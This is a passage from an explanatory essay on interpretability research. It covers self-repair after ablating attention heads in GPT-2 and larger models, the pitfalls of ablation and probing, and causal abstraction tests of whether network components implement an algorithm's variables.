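2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) collect this information and add it to the final position. It makes later heads give less weight to "John".
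3. Three name mover heads therefore give most of their weight to "Mary", and copy that name into the stream, which raises its score.

Two more heads, the negative name movers, work against the answer by lowering the score of the name they attend to.

To test the second step, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on sentences where the two names had swapped places. The margin fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favored "John". If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" should also cause errors, without any change to the model's internals. The model favored "John" 23 percent of the time when the researchers added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, but only 0.4 percent of the time when the added sentence mentioned John instead.

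### Eight backups

Most steps of the circuit involve several similar heads, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to look for copies they had missed. To their surprise, the margin fell by only 5 percent. Other heads now supplied the name, and the researchers labeled eight of them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two attended mainly to "John". After the removal, one of the negative name movers reversed its effect and began to favor "Mary".

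Gong and colleagues, whose proof about dormant backups was discussed earlier with the toy network, measured this handover on similar sentences. Removing the name movers reduced the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' combined contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their usual output, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' increased contribution helped preserve the answer. The backups responded specifically to the loss of the name movers, since removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, did not trigger the same backups.

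### Direct contribution and the effect of removal

Researchers calculate the contributions in these experiments without removing any components. Since each component adds its output to the stream, they can divide the final score into one part per component. If we ignore the rescaling, we get a head's direct contribution to a token's score by multiplying each number in the head's output by the corresponding weight for that token and adding the results. For example, if a head adds (2, −1) and the weights for "Mary" are (0.4, 0.3), the head contributes 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.5.

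Removing this head should lower the score for "Mary" by 0.5 if nothing else changes. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) consider a case where the score falls by only 0.2. They call the remaining 0.3 self-repair. Removing a head can also have a larger effect than its direct contribution. S-inhibition heads matter mostly because they steer the name movers, so their direct contribution to the score is a poor measure of their importance.

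Self-repair can happen without a backup. In the made-up example below, a head contributes 1.0 to the right answer in each of two networks. One network has a backup, and the other has a brake, a component that partly cancels the head's contribution.

| Contribution to the score | Backup: intact | Backup: head removed | Brake: intact | Brake: head removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
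| The backup or brake | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Everything else | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

In both networks, removing the head causes a drop of only 0.3, so 0.7 counts as self-repair. But in the network with the brake, this happens because one component has stopped opposing the head, not because another has taken over its job.

Rescaling can also produce self-repair. Before computing the scores, the model divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies whatever is left. Suppose the right answer has a score of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head amplifies the rest by 2 percent. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no component has acted as a backup.

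### Larger models and ordinary text

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as GPT-2 small. The model had to complete facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When the researchers ablated a whole layer of attention heads, a later attention layer often contributed more, like the mythical Hydra growing new heads. Late layers of neurons, which had been lowering the score of the most probable answer, also lowered it less. For ablated layers in the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

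Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't required, though it may still encourage self-repair in GPT-2. They conjecture that training itself might occasionally break components and so reward robustness.

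Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several models as the models processed ordinary text. On average, the rest of the network partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely. For the same head, the network might make up for the loss on one token and not on another. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the right token scored higher without the head. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30 percent of the repair to rescaling. Small groups of neurons, many of which normally lower the right token's score, accounted for much of the rest, but the groups changed from one text to another. For one head they studied closely, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of tokens.

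### Backups or brakes

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like self-repair is mostly the easing of suppression that was present all along. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the signal for the answer. They turned this signal down in steps, from full strength through zero to its opposite, rather than only removing it. Of the 81 components they examined, 68 changed nearly linearly with the signal, whereas an emergency backup would do nothing until the signal was weak enough and then jump. Of those 68, 52 pushed harder toward the right answer as the signal weakened. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test also changed nearly linearly, all in the opposite direction to the signal.

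This is good evidence against an emergency switch, but a backup could also respond in proportion to the loss. Gong and colleagues' backups contributed 0.57 when the name movers were at full strength and 1.68 when they were gone. That change is in the direction Ahmad and colleagues predict, but the backups, taken together, supported the right answer in both cases, so it seems odd to call them brakes. Gong and colleagues also found that the more name movers they removed, the more the backups responded, which fits a gradual response better than a switch.

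*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both mechanisms operate. It divides the repair in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, into weaker opposition from heads that suppress the answer, changes in the other heads and neurons, and rescaling. After ten heads were removed, the changes in other components supplied 0.51 of a total repair of 0.97. But that figure is a net change across the rest of the network, so it could include weaker opposition from components that the study did not classify as suppressing the answer. The study also found compensation when the heads stayed in place but worked less accurately because their weights had been rounded to save memory, so self-repair isn't just a reaction to the artificial removal of heads.

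### What replaces the missing output

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation, a form of activation patching, uses the head's output on another text. Zero is not a neutral value, because later layers may rely on the head's usual average. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that an unexpected zero can itself be a strong signal.

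*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that resample ablation keeps whatever the two texts have in common, and that a mean over similar texts does the same. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names because a mean over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name is repeated, which the model needs for the task.

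All three methods can give later layers inputs they never received in training. Suppose two heads each write 4 when the answer is "Mary" and 6 when it is "John". In training, later layers always receive either 4 and 4 or 6 and 6. Now suppose we ablate the first head on a sentence whose answer is "John".

| Ablation | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Zero | 0 | 6 |
| Mean | 5 | 6 |
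| Resample, from a "Mary" sentence | 4 | 6 |

The first head never writes 0 or 5. It writes 4, but never while the second head writes 6. Training has not shaped how later layers respond to any of these pairs, so a change in the output could reflect an erratic response to the pair as much as the loss of the first head's information.

Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head distorts the rescaling more than mean ablation or resampling does. On the tokens where one head in a small model contributed most, zeroing it amplified the rest of the stream 100 percent of the time, compared with 98.75 percent for mean ablation and 90.66 percent for resampling. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting it. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, however, Morcos and colleagues did less damage by setting units to zero than by setting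 them to their averages.

The backups in the name task don't seem to depend on the type of ablation. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much more their removal mattered once the name movers were gone. With zero, mean or resample ablation, a known backup ranked above another head in 94 to 97 percent of comparisons. When they ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, this fell to between 60 and 75 percent.

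### Whether an idle backup is part of the task

A backup head that contributes nothing in the intact network is not part of how that network does the task, but it becomes part of how the damaged network does the task once the name movers are removed. The intact and damaged networks are two different backgrounds in Baumgartner and Casini's sense.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless included the backups in their circuit. They wanted a description that would still match the model after further removals, just as an account of the A-or-B network must mention B to predict what happens without A. This goal is reasonable, but it requires describing what the network can do as well as what it is doing. Even with the backups, their circuit did not meet this goal. A deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, leaving their margins up to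 3.09 apart.

The real backups, though, already supplied 0.57 of the margin before anyone removed a head. By that measure, they are minor constituents that become major ones. Rushing and Nanda add that these heads also copy names in ordinary text, and that they start doing so in the name task if they receive the input that normally goes to the name movers. Perhaps many heads can do the job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that it is done. This would explain the backups, but not why some other kinds of head, such as those that continue repeated sequences, seem to have no backups.

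Brains usually recover more slowly and by other means. The songbirds that lost Nif took hours or days to regain their song, probably because their neurons adjusted. GPT-2's weights stay fixed, so the model doesn't improve as it processes more sentences. Its later heads produce different outputs within a single pass through the layers because removing earlier heads changes their input. The closest parallel in animals is the mice whose hemispheres quickly restored each other's choice signal.

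Testing immediately after an ablation, which helps limit compensation in animals, therefore does not limit it in a language model. Researchers can instead hold all the later components at their usual outputs, which nobody can do in a brain. But this measures only the head's direct contribution and misses its usual effects through other components.

### Removing one neuron in a thousand

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026) found that ablation caused large and specific losses in large models despite self-repair. The researchers gave 46 tasks to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two nearly identical versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

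The researchers estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two versions by how sensitive the answer was to that neuron. For each task, they took the top 0.1 percent of neurons, replaced their activity with that from the other version, and tested the model on all the other tasks.

| Neurons important for | Loss of accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
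|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 percent | Under 0.5 percent |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 percent | 3.0 percent |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 percent | 4.1 percent |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 percent | 2.0 percent |

Across all pairs of tasks, the average loss was 25.9 percent when both tasks were of the same kind and 2.5 percent when they were of different kinds. The first average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks and so for 380 of the 580 same-kind pairs. If each kind counted equally, the same-kind average would be about 19 percent.

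The ablations are unlikely to have just disrupted the models in general, because performance on other kinds of task fell only slightly. Replacing a neuron's activity with its activity on the other version removes information and also pushes the model toward the wrong answer, but zero and mean ablation gave similar results. Shared vocabulary doesn't seem to explain the pattern either, because GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

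Han and colleagues chose the four groups to match networks in the human brain, and concluded that the models are organized similarly. But for many of the tasks, nobody has checked which brain network people use.

The large losses show that any backups in these models could not fully replace the missing neurons. The models may still have backups, because the researchers chose neurons by their importance in the intact model, and Gong and colleagues' proof implies that this would miss a fully dormant backup. The smaller loss in social reasoning could mean that the social tasks share fewer important neurons or that other neurons compensated. Measuring how much the remaining neurons contribute before and after the ablation would help to tell which.

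## Information that can be read out of a network but may not be used

Han and colleagues started with tasks and looked for the neurons that mattered for those tasks. Many researchers instead start with a piece of information, such as a word's part of speech, and look for it in a network's activity, usually by probing. They run the network on many sentences, record its activity at each word, and train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the word's part of speech from that activity. If the probe does well on new sentences, the part of speech is called decodable.

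Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare decodable but unused information to the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't use that information. According to the philosophical theories they draw on, activity represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behavior in a way that is relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Probing tests only whether the activity carries the information.

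### Properties that a task does not need

Around 2020, several groups showed that, in practice, information can be decodable from a network without the network using it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some networks learned from ordinary sentence pairs, and others only from pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help them find the answer.

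The researchers then probed both groups for tense, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. In one type of network, the probe was right 82.9 percent of the time after ordinary training and 82.8 percent after training on the past tense alone. The results were similar when they probed for whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information was there from the start, because the networks began with a list of numbers for each word that an earlier program had learned from other text. When they began with random numbers instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63 percent, but it was still about the same whether or not tense had been useful.

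In a simpler experiment, networks judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The "c" had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe could detect which strings contained it. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information, perhaps because they had less capacity.

Training has to shape an image classifier's waterfall detector, but a probe can also find properties that training did not shape. The probe can combine hundreds of activation values, so it may recover information that only passed through the network from the input.

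### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, added an intervention to the probing of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. A linear probe multiplies each number in BERT's activity by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity. The researchers trained a probe to predict a property, removed the probe's direction from the activity, and repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common label. For example, if the activity is (3, 5) and the probe uses only the first number, removing its direction leaves (0, 5).

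In the first experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and it predicted that word correctly about 94 percent of the time. The researchers removed each property from BERT's last layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

| Property | Probe's accuracy (and by guessing) | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
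|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) percent | 7.1 percent | 12.3 percent |
| Part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) percent | 61.9 percent | 89.7 percent |
| Type of name, such as a person or place | 93.5 (86.1) percent | 83.1 percent | 92.6 percent |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1 (59.3) percent | 94.2 percent | 93.8 percent |

Part of speech clearly mattered. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did no harm. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because the researchers had to remove 738 of 768 directions, and removing that many at random was nearly as destructive. Across the six properties they tested, the probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removal, though six is a small number for a correlation.

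BERT predicted hidden words correctly 57 percent of the time, and removing part-of-speech information reduced this to 33 percent. Accuracy fell most for small grammatical words, from 82 to 17 percent on words like "the" and "a", compared with 43 to 34 percent on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate".

This method has an advantage over ablating one component at a time. If A and B in the toy network were copies of a property in the same layer, the method would remove both, so neither could compensate for the loss of the other. But it would also remove the unused copy, C, so it could not show which of the three the network had used.

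A null result applies only to the layer tested. BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries before the last layer, since removing them from some middle layers did reduce its accuracy on hidden words. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers sometimes recovered a property after its removal. When removal does reduce accuracy, the cause may be the loss of other properties that vary with the target. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its final step. This restored its accuracy for most properties but not for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

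### Categories in the human brain

Information decoded from brain scans may also go unused. For example, Chang and colleagues decoded patterns that people with aphantasia said they could not picture. Nobody can remove a direction from a person's brain activity, but researchers can check whether the decoded information is related to behavior. According to *Decoding the Brain*, researchers in one of the earliest such studies reasoned that if people use the information, it should be easier to decode when they answer correctly.

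Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, used reaction times to test whether the brain uses the information a classifier can decode. Suppose a classifier draws a boundary that separates brain activity for animals and people from activity for inanimate objects. An object whose activity is far from the boundary is easy for the classifier to categorize. If the brain uses a similar boundary, people should categorize that object quickly.

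Researchers analyzed brain scans of two groups of 15 people looking at 92 or 118 pictures, and collected reaction times from other people online. In the first group, a classifier could tell animate from inanimate things at 11,745 locations in the brain, but distance from the classifier's boundary predicted reaction times to animate things at only 6,410. In the second group, the numbers were 8,824 and 2,015. The relationship between distance and reaction time was strongest toward the front of the underside of the temporal lobe. A classifier could tell faces from bodies at 10,661 locations, but distance from its boundary predicted reaction times to faces at only 226.

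Locations that passed only the first test may still contain information that people use. The scanned participants were doing an unrelated task, and a weak relationship is easy to miss with so few people. No location predicted reaction times to inanimate things, although people can recognize them. Passing both tests doesn't prove use either, because an unused copy of the activity that guides behavior would predict reaction times just as well. Grootswagers and colleagues note that their method does not establish a causal link.

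### Testing for a variable in an algorithm

Removing a property can show that a network needs it, but not how the network uses it. The method of causal abstraction tests the more precise claim that part of a network plays the role of a variable in a proposed algorithm. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) explain that researchers already know every number inside a network but want a simple algorithm that describes those numbers faithfully. The danger is a "just-so" story that fits the network's answers but is unrelated to how it computes them.

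Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and we think it first computes a + b and then adds c. We also think we have found the component that holds a + b. To test this, we use two inputs, called the base and the source.

1. Run the network on the base, 1, 2, 3. It should answer 6, and the component should hold 3.
2. Run it on the source, 4, 5, 6. It should answer 15, and the component should hold 9.
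3. Run it on the base again, but replace the component's activity with its activity from the source.
4. Do the same in the algorithm. With a + b set to 9 and c still 3, the answer is 12.

If the network also changes its answer from 6 to 12, it has passed. If the component is an unused copy of a + b, the answer stays at 6, even though a probe could read a + b from it perfectly. This operation, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching plus a prediction of the network's new answer. It also bears on Millière and Buckner's other two conditions, because the component now holds the wrong value for a + b and the network's answer is wrong by exactly the expected amount.

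One pair of inputs isn't enough, however. Each number in the source is 3 more than the matching number in the base, so replacing the sum of any two of them adds 6 to the answer. A less regular source, such as 4, 6, 10, distinguishes more of the possibilities.

| What the component holds | Answer with source 4, 5, 6 | Answer with source 4, 6, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
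| a + c | 12 | 16 |
| a only | 9 | 9 |
| One of two copies of a + b that the network averages | 9 | 9.5 |
| An unused copy of a + b | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the share on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

Real networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose one neuron holds (a + b) + 3c, another holds (a + b) − c, and the network answers with their average. The neurons hold 12 and 0 on the base input, and 27 and 3 on the source input. Giving the base run the source's a + b should change its answer to 9 + 3 = 12. Replacing only the first neuron's value with its source value gives 13.5, and replacing only the second's gives 7.5, so neither neuron alone represents a + b. But we can recover a + b by adding the first neuron to three times the second and dividing by 4. If we set a + b to its source value of 9 and keep c at 3, the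 neurons become 18 and 6, and the answer is 12.

Finding the variable in such a network requires a mapping between its neurons and the algorithm's variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to learn this mapping automatically, by adjusting it until interchange interventions give the answers that the algorithm predicts. This causes a problem, because the mapping is trained to pass the test that is used to judge it.

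### Mappings that do the work themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any network that solves a task can be matched to almost any algorithm for it, if the mapping between the two can be arbitrarily complex. Their main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that each layer could lead to any of the possible answers, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's variables.

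Roughly, each input produces a different pattern of activity in a layer, so an unrestricted mapping can work like a lookup table, assigning each pattern whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After an interchange, the mapping can convert the result into some pattern that makes the later layers give the predicted answer.

Such mappings can be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained complicated ones on language models that had to name the right person, the task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. The proposed algorithm had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. The match was 100 percent even for untrained models with random connections, which could not do the task, so the mapping must have supplied the solution.

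*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this problem to much older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a simple enough theory of computation, nearly every physical system carries out nearly every computation. Many people assumed that requiring the right causal relations would avoid this conclusion. Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that we also need limits on how we match physical states to the computation.

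The obvious limit is to allow only linear mappings, like the one in the two-neuron example. With these, the match in Sutter and colleagues' largest model improved as the model learned the task, and was nearly perfect only when the model was fully trained. But using a linear mapping assumes that the network stores its variables in a linear form, and some networks apparently don't. The match was also sometimes better than the model's accuracy, so even a linear mapping may have supplied part of the solution.

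Linear mappings can also make an unused component look important. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives a network an extra neuron that affects nothing and shows that a mapping can combine it with a direction the network does use. In a small example, neuron U feeds the output and neuron V feeds nothing. Both are 0 on the base input, while U is 0 and V is 10 on the source input. A mapping treats their average as one variable and their difference as another. The average is 0 on the base and 5 on the source. If we replace the base's average with the source's and keep the base's difference of 0, both neurons become 5. The output changes because U has changed, even though U was 0 on both inputs and replacing either neuron alone would have had no effect.

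Such a mapping can exploit the kind of useless information that Ravichander and colleagues found. One safeguard is to check what the intervention does to the neurons that feed the output. Here it forced U to 5 when neither input had done so. This resembles what Craver and colleagues warn against in their matching condition, which is stimulating a neuron in a way that the task never does.

Testing a mapping on new inputs is another safeguard. A mapping learned on small numbers should still find a + b when the numbers are 40, 50 and 60, but a lookup table would fail. Sutter and colleagues' mappings worked on new sentences containing familiar names, but failed when the names were new too. The test inputs therefore have to differ from the training inputs in ways that a memorized mapping can't handle. Another useful check is to fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained network. If the match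 is just as good there, the trained network's match is weak evidence about what it learned.

### Several explanations that pass

Another objection doesn't depend on complicated mappings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough for them to check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

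A search for parts of a network that could compute XOR with everything else removed found 85. These had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, in terms of logical steps such as AND and OR. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their variables under interchange interventions. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

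Some of this variety is harmless. In the A-or-B network, A alone can reproduce the output, and so can B. These findings don't conflict unless someone claims that one of them is the only part that produces the output. But it is a problem when two different algorithms pass the same causal test, because at most one of them may describe the steps the network takes.

The problem is probably worse here because XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Training a network on up to four logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations that passed. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Méloux and colleagues concede that large language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why.

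One of several replies is that an explanation only has to predict and control what a network does, so it doesn't matter if other explanations exist. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change a model's behavior. It is less helpful for deciding whether a component is a constituent, because two explanations can predict the same outputs but differ about that component.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not help much either, because many of the explanations in the experiment were about equally simple. A better option is to accept an explanation only if it passes several different kinds of test and the components it leaves out are shown to make no difference. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even then, agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions need not show where in the network each variable is. Locating the variables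 requires assigning each one its own separate part of the network and testing the assignment.

### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behavior, and its causal role is the operation it performs. One intervention can establish relevance but leave many possible roles open. For example, silencing LIP biased monkeys' choices, but this did not show whether LIP accumulates evidence or directs attention.

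Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a role by stating the operation in advance and working out what it predicts. Researchers should say where and when an intervention will have an effect, which later quantities it will change and by how much, and which it will not change. These predictions have to differ from those of other plausible roles.

In the addition network, suppose that setting a component to zero makes every answer wrong. The component might hold a + b. It might also hold the number 10 on every input, with a later layer subtracting 10 again, which would make it a standing condition. Replacing its activity with its activity on another input distinguishes the two, because a component that is always 10 will be unaffected. If it does hold a + b, several other things should be true:

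- Changing c, or adding 1 to a while subtracting 1 from b, doesn't change what the component holds.
- Replacing its activity changes the answer by the difference in a + b, including for numbers larger than any used to find it.
- The effect passes through the step that adds c, so holding that step's output fixed abolishes it.
- If the network also reports c separately, that report stays the same.

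A component that held b + c would fail the first of these tests, and an unused copy of a + b would fail the second.

Wang and colleagues made GPT-2 small favor the wrong name by replacing the output of its S-inhibition heads. This is stronger evidence than zeroing the heads, which could have shown only that the model needed them. But it doesn't show whether the heads pass on the repeated name itself or its position in the sentence. Comparing pairs of sentences that differ in only one of these can distinguish the two possibilities.
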